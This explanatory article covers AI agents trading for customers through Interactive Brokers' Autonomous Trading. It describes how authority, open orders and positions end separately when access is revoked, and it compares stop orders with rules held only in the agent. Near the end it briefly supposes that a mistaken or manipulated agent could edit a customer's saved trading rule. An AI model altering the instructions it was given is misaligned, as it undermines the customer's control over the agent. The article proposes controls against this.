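Logging an agent out or revoking its access stops it from sending new orders, but orders it has already sent may stay in the market. Interactive Brokers launched Autonomous Trading, which lets an AI agent trade for a customer, on 21 October 2026. Unlike the drafts in Inskip's test, the agent's orders do not each need the customer's approval. The customer can revoke the agent's access at any time, but according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, doing so "does not automatically cancel pending or partially filled orders".

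### A separate partition and a qualifying record

The agent trades only in an AI Partition, a part of the customer's account that she funds with cash from her main account. She can't move existing shares into it, and Interactive Brokers limits the funding. The agent can trade eligible stocks and options on stocks. It can't borrow money, sell shares the customer doesn't own, or trade fractional shares, penny stocks or Canadian stocks.

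Besides market orders, the partition accepts three types of order:

- A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept.
- A stop order becomes a market order once the price reaches a set level.
- A stop-limit order becomes a limit order at that level.

All four are Day orders, so any part that hasn't traded expires at the end of the trading day.

Only individual accounts without margin qualify for Autonomous Trading. In October, Interactive Brokers also required US customers to make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, reviewing and submitting each AI-drafted order themselves. The broker's Irish site now offers a 12-question test as an alternative to these trades.

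The ten trades give a customer some experience of her agent's mistakes and the test measures only her own knowledge, but neither requires her to practise taking over the agent's open orders. She could try this safely in a simulated account. However, the broker told readers of Praissman's (2026) guide, *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account*, that customers could not limit the AI connection to a simulated account. Inskip found that Webull's local server starts in a test environment by default.

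### What the broker discloses about access and records

The product page doesn't specify how long the agent's authorisation lasts. It mentions notifications when trades execute but doesn't describe a log of the agent's requests. In the US, the broker still has to keep a ticket for every order.

A notification about a completed trade doesn't list the orders that are still open. Suppose the agent places an order at 13:50, the customer revokes its access at 14:05, and the order trades at 14:20. She might conclude from the notification that the revocation failed. A log with all three times would show that the agent sent the order while it still had permission. The platform could make this clearer by listing the orders still open in its record of the revocation.

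She would probably bear any loss from the leftover order, because Interactive Brokers holds customers responsible for all orders from their accounts. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects US customers when a broker fails, covers missing assets but not investment losses, according to the financial comparison site Finder.

### Authority, orders and positions end separately

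An agent's authority is its permission to send requests. An open order is an instruction that the broker or exchange has accepted but not yet completed. A position is what the customer owns or owes after a trade. Each ends in a different way:

| | What ends it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Expiry or revocation | Open orders and positions |
| Open order | A completed trade, a cancellation or the end of the trading day | Any shares or options already bought or sold |
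| Position | A trade that closes it, or the expiry of an option | The gain or loss |

A partly filled order leaves both an order and a position. Suppose the agent orders 100 shares and has bought 60 when the customer revokes its access. She owns 60 shares, and the order can still buy the other 40. Cancelling the order prevents further purchases but doesn't sell the 60.

Some positions also carry obligations. One of the broker's sample instructions is to sell weekly call options every Monday against lots of 100 shares. The seller of a call receives a payment and must deliver the shares at an agreed price if the buyer demands them. If the agent sells a call on Monday and loses access on Tuesday, the customer still has that obligation until the option expires or she buys it back.

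An agent can also lose access without the customer intending to stop it. Interactive Brokers told Praissman's readers that each account can connect to only one AI platform at a time, and that authorising another disconnects the first. A customer who tries ChatGPT could therefore disconnect the Claude agent that was monitoring her shares.

Technical faults can have the same effect. *IBKR Connector always returns "We couldn't connect your account"* (BukeLy, 2026) reports that ChatGPT showed the Interactive Brokers connection as active while every request failed. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, a user of Cursor, an AI coding tool, reported that the software obtained a new access token every five minutes but kept sending the expired one. These are individual reports, but they show why a "connected" label is poor evidence that an agent can still act.

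### A stop order at the broker and a rule in the agent

Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $50 and plans to sell them if the price falls to $45. Its session ends, and later that day the price reaches $40.

If the agent placed a stop order after the purchase, the broker already has the instruction to sell, and the order triggers at $45 without another request from the agent. The customer loses $500, ignoring slippage, which is the difference between the trigger price and the price she actually receives. If the agent was only watching the price and planned to send an order at $45, no sale takes place. The customer still owns the shares at $40 and has lost $1,000.

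Slippage can remove much of that benefit. If bad news drops the price from $46 to $41, a stop order might sell at $41, for a loss of $900. A stop-limit order with a limit of $44 wouldn't sell at all unless the price recovered. A stop order can also sell shares just before they rise again, but it still carries out the plan to sell at $45 after the agent has lost its access.

Under Autonomous Trading, this protection lasts only until the end of the day. Suppose the agent buys the shares and places the stop order on Monday, then loses its access that afternoon. The table shows the customer's loss if the price falls to $40 on Monday or on Tuesday:

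| Protection | Loss if the price falls on Monday | Loss if the price falls on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Day stop order at the broker | $500 | $1,000 |
| Stop order that lasts until cancelled | $500 | $500 |
| Rule only in the agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Outside the partition, Interactive Brokers supports orders that last until cancelled. TradersPost, a company that connects automated strategies to brokers, lists them in its guide *Interactive Brokers* among the orders it can send. The partition's one-day limit prevents a forgotten purchase order from executing the following week, but it also removes a forgotten stop order. The broker could keep the limit for purchases and allow longer-lasting stop orders that sell shares already in the partition.

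A customer who gives the sample instruction "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis" may not know how her position is protected. For shares bought at $50, the agent could place a stop order at $42.50 or keep checking the price. She can find out which by looking at her open orders. It would be safer to tell the agent to place a stop order after every purchase and renew it each morning, though renewal still depends on the agent having access.

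Some rules can't be written as a stop order. In its launch announcement, Interactive Brokers suggests telling an agent to check the portfolio each morning and reduce any position above 10% of its value to 8%. Whether a position exceeds 10% depends on the value of everything else in the portfolio, so no single stop price can replace the rule. When the agent's access ends, the customer has to do the calculation herself.

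Access can also end after the agent buys the shares but before it places the stop order, which leaves the shares unprotected. Some brokers accept linked orders, in which a completed purchase automatically activates the stop. Inskip reports that agents can place linked orders at Webull.

### What to do with open orders when access ends

Suppose that, as well as the 100 shares and the stop order at $45, the agent has left a limit order to buy another 100 shares at $47. Its access ends while the price is still above $47, and the price then falls steadily to $40 on the same day. The platform could handle the two orders in four ways:

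| Choice | What happens | Loss at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both orders | The account buys 100 shares at $47 and sells 100 at $45 | $1,200 |
| Cancel both orders | The customer keeps the original 100 shares | $1,000 |
| Cancel only the order that adds risk | The account buys nothing and sells 100 shares at $45 | $500 |
| Ask the customer | The result depends on her response | $500 if she cancels only the purchase, $1,200 if she does nothing |

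Cancelling everything prevents the extra purchase but also removes the stop order. CrossTrade's *How to Cancel NinjaTrader Orders with an AI Agent*, a guide for another trading platform, warns that cancelling a protective order leaves the position exposed and advises users to check their positions after any cancellation.

Some exchanges offer professional trading firms a setting called cancel on disconnect. If a firm's connection drops, the exchange cancels the open orders it sent through that connection. The setting is useful for a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell the same security. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $49.98 and sell at $50.02, then loses its connection just before bad news reduces the security's value to $48. Without the setting, other traders could sell to it at $49.98 because it couldn't update its price.

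A retail customer may instead want orders to stay open after the agent loses access, because a stop order is most useful when nobody is watching the price. Cancelling orders also doesn't close positions, so a market maker that has already bought 10,000 shares still has to sell them or accept the risk of holding them.

The trigger for cancelling orders would also need to change for AI agents. The platform could cancel orders when the customer revokes permission, when the whole authorisation expires, or when the agent fails to send a regular signal. A broken connection isn't a reliable sign that the agent has stopped, because MCP requests no longer depend on a continuous protocol session. The platform also shouldn't cancel orders whenever an access token expires, because the agent may obtain a new one seconds later.

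Cancelling only the orders that add risk gives the best result in the example, but the platform can't assume that every purchase adds risk and every sale reduces it. It could instead calculate whether each order would increase the account's largest possible loss. The 100 shares bought at $50 can lose at most $5,000. Buying another 100 at $47 would raise that to $9,700, so the platform should cancel that order. An order to pay $100 for an option to sell the customer's 100 shares at $45 would reduce her largest possible loss to $600 until the option expires, so the platform should keep that order even though it is a purchase.

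The calculation also has to cover orders that depend on one another. If the agent has sold a call option against the 100 shares, selling the shares leaves the customer obligated to deliver shares she no longer owns. The partition's ban on short selling may block this sale, but a platform without that ban would need to treat the shares and the option as one position.

The best choice also depends on how access ended. A customer who has just revoked it is at her screen, so the platform can show her the open orders and let her choose which to cancel. If she suspects theft, she may want to cancel all of them and place new protective orders herself. After an automatic expiry, she may be asleep. The platform could then cancel the orders that add risk, keep the protective ones and send her an alert. It would also need to extend any protective Day orders, which would otherwise expire at the close.

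An agent whose trading permission had expired could still tell the customer that the shares had no stop order if it kept permission to read the account. Interactive Brokers' *Session Authentication* describes how a program that uses the broker's Web API can have a read-only session without the trading session it needs to place orders. It is unclear whether Autonomous Trading works the same way.

An order may also trade before the cancellation reaches the exchange, and B2Broker warns that nobody can undo a completed trade or a cancelled order. The platform should therefore show each order's final status, not just confirm that it has requested a cancellation.

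### Starting again without the old session's memory

A new session may not have the conversation, plans or notes from the previous one. This is likely when the customer switches AI platforms, since ChatGPT won't normally have her conversation with Claude. It can also happen when an agent restarts on the same platform.

Suppose the first session left the order to buy 100 shares at $47 open, and a new agent receives the same instruction. If the agent checks only the customer's positions, it finds no shares and places a second order. When the price falls to $47, both orders fill and the customer owns 200 shares. The agent therefore has to check open orders as well as balances and positions.

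The order of these checks matters because a trade can happen between them. If the agent reads the positions first, it finds no shares. The old order may then trade, and when the agent reads the open orders, it finds none. It has missed the purchase in both places. A safer procedure is:

1. Read the open orders.
2. Read the cash balance, the positions and the day's completed trades.
3. Read the open orders again, and start over if anything has changed.
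4. Compare the results with the customer's instructions and any saved plan.
5. Restore missing protection, or ask the customer about it, before buying anything else.

Agents connected to Interactive Brokers can get this information from the platform. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that the connection covers positions, open orders and trade history. For customers who write their own trading software, Interactive Brokers' *Request & Modify Orders* (2023) explains how to retrieve all live orders before changing or cancelling them. An order history is enough for these checks, so the agent doesn't need access to the audit log.

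The old agent's notes are a weaker source than the platform's data. One of Praissman's readers complained that an option order Grok had created and sent never appeared in the broker's list of AI instructions. The notes from that session could list an order the broker never received, or a stop order that expired at Monday's close. When the two sources disagree about an order, the agent should use the platform's data.

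However, the platform's data can show that the customer owns 100 shares bought at $50, but it may not show that the old agent intended to sell them at $45. In an article on using AI assistants, Interactive Brokers recommends first asking for a summary of the account and its current exposures, and keeping a log of the assumptions behind each trade and the next review point. A customer could save the $45 rule in such a log and give it to the new agent. She should keep the original where the agent can't edit it, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could change the rule for every later session.

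A platform could refuse a new session's first order until the agent has requested the account's open orders and positions. This would catch agents that skip the check, but it wouldn't prove that the language model had used the information correctly. A 100-share limit that counts both the shares the customer owns and those in open buy orders would be a stronger control against the duplicate purchase. The broker would then reject the second order even if the new agent had misread the account.
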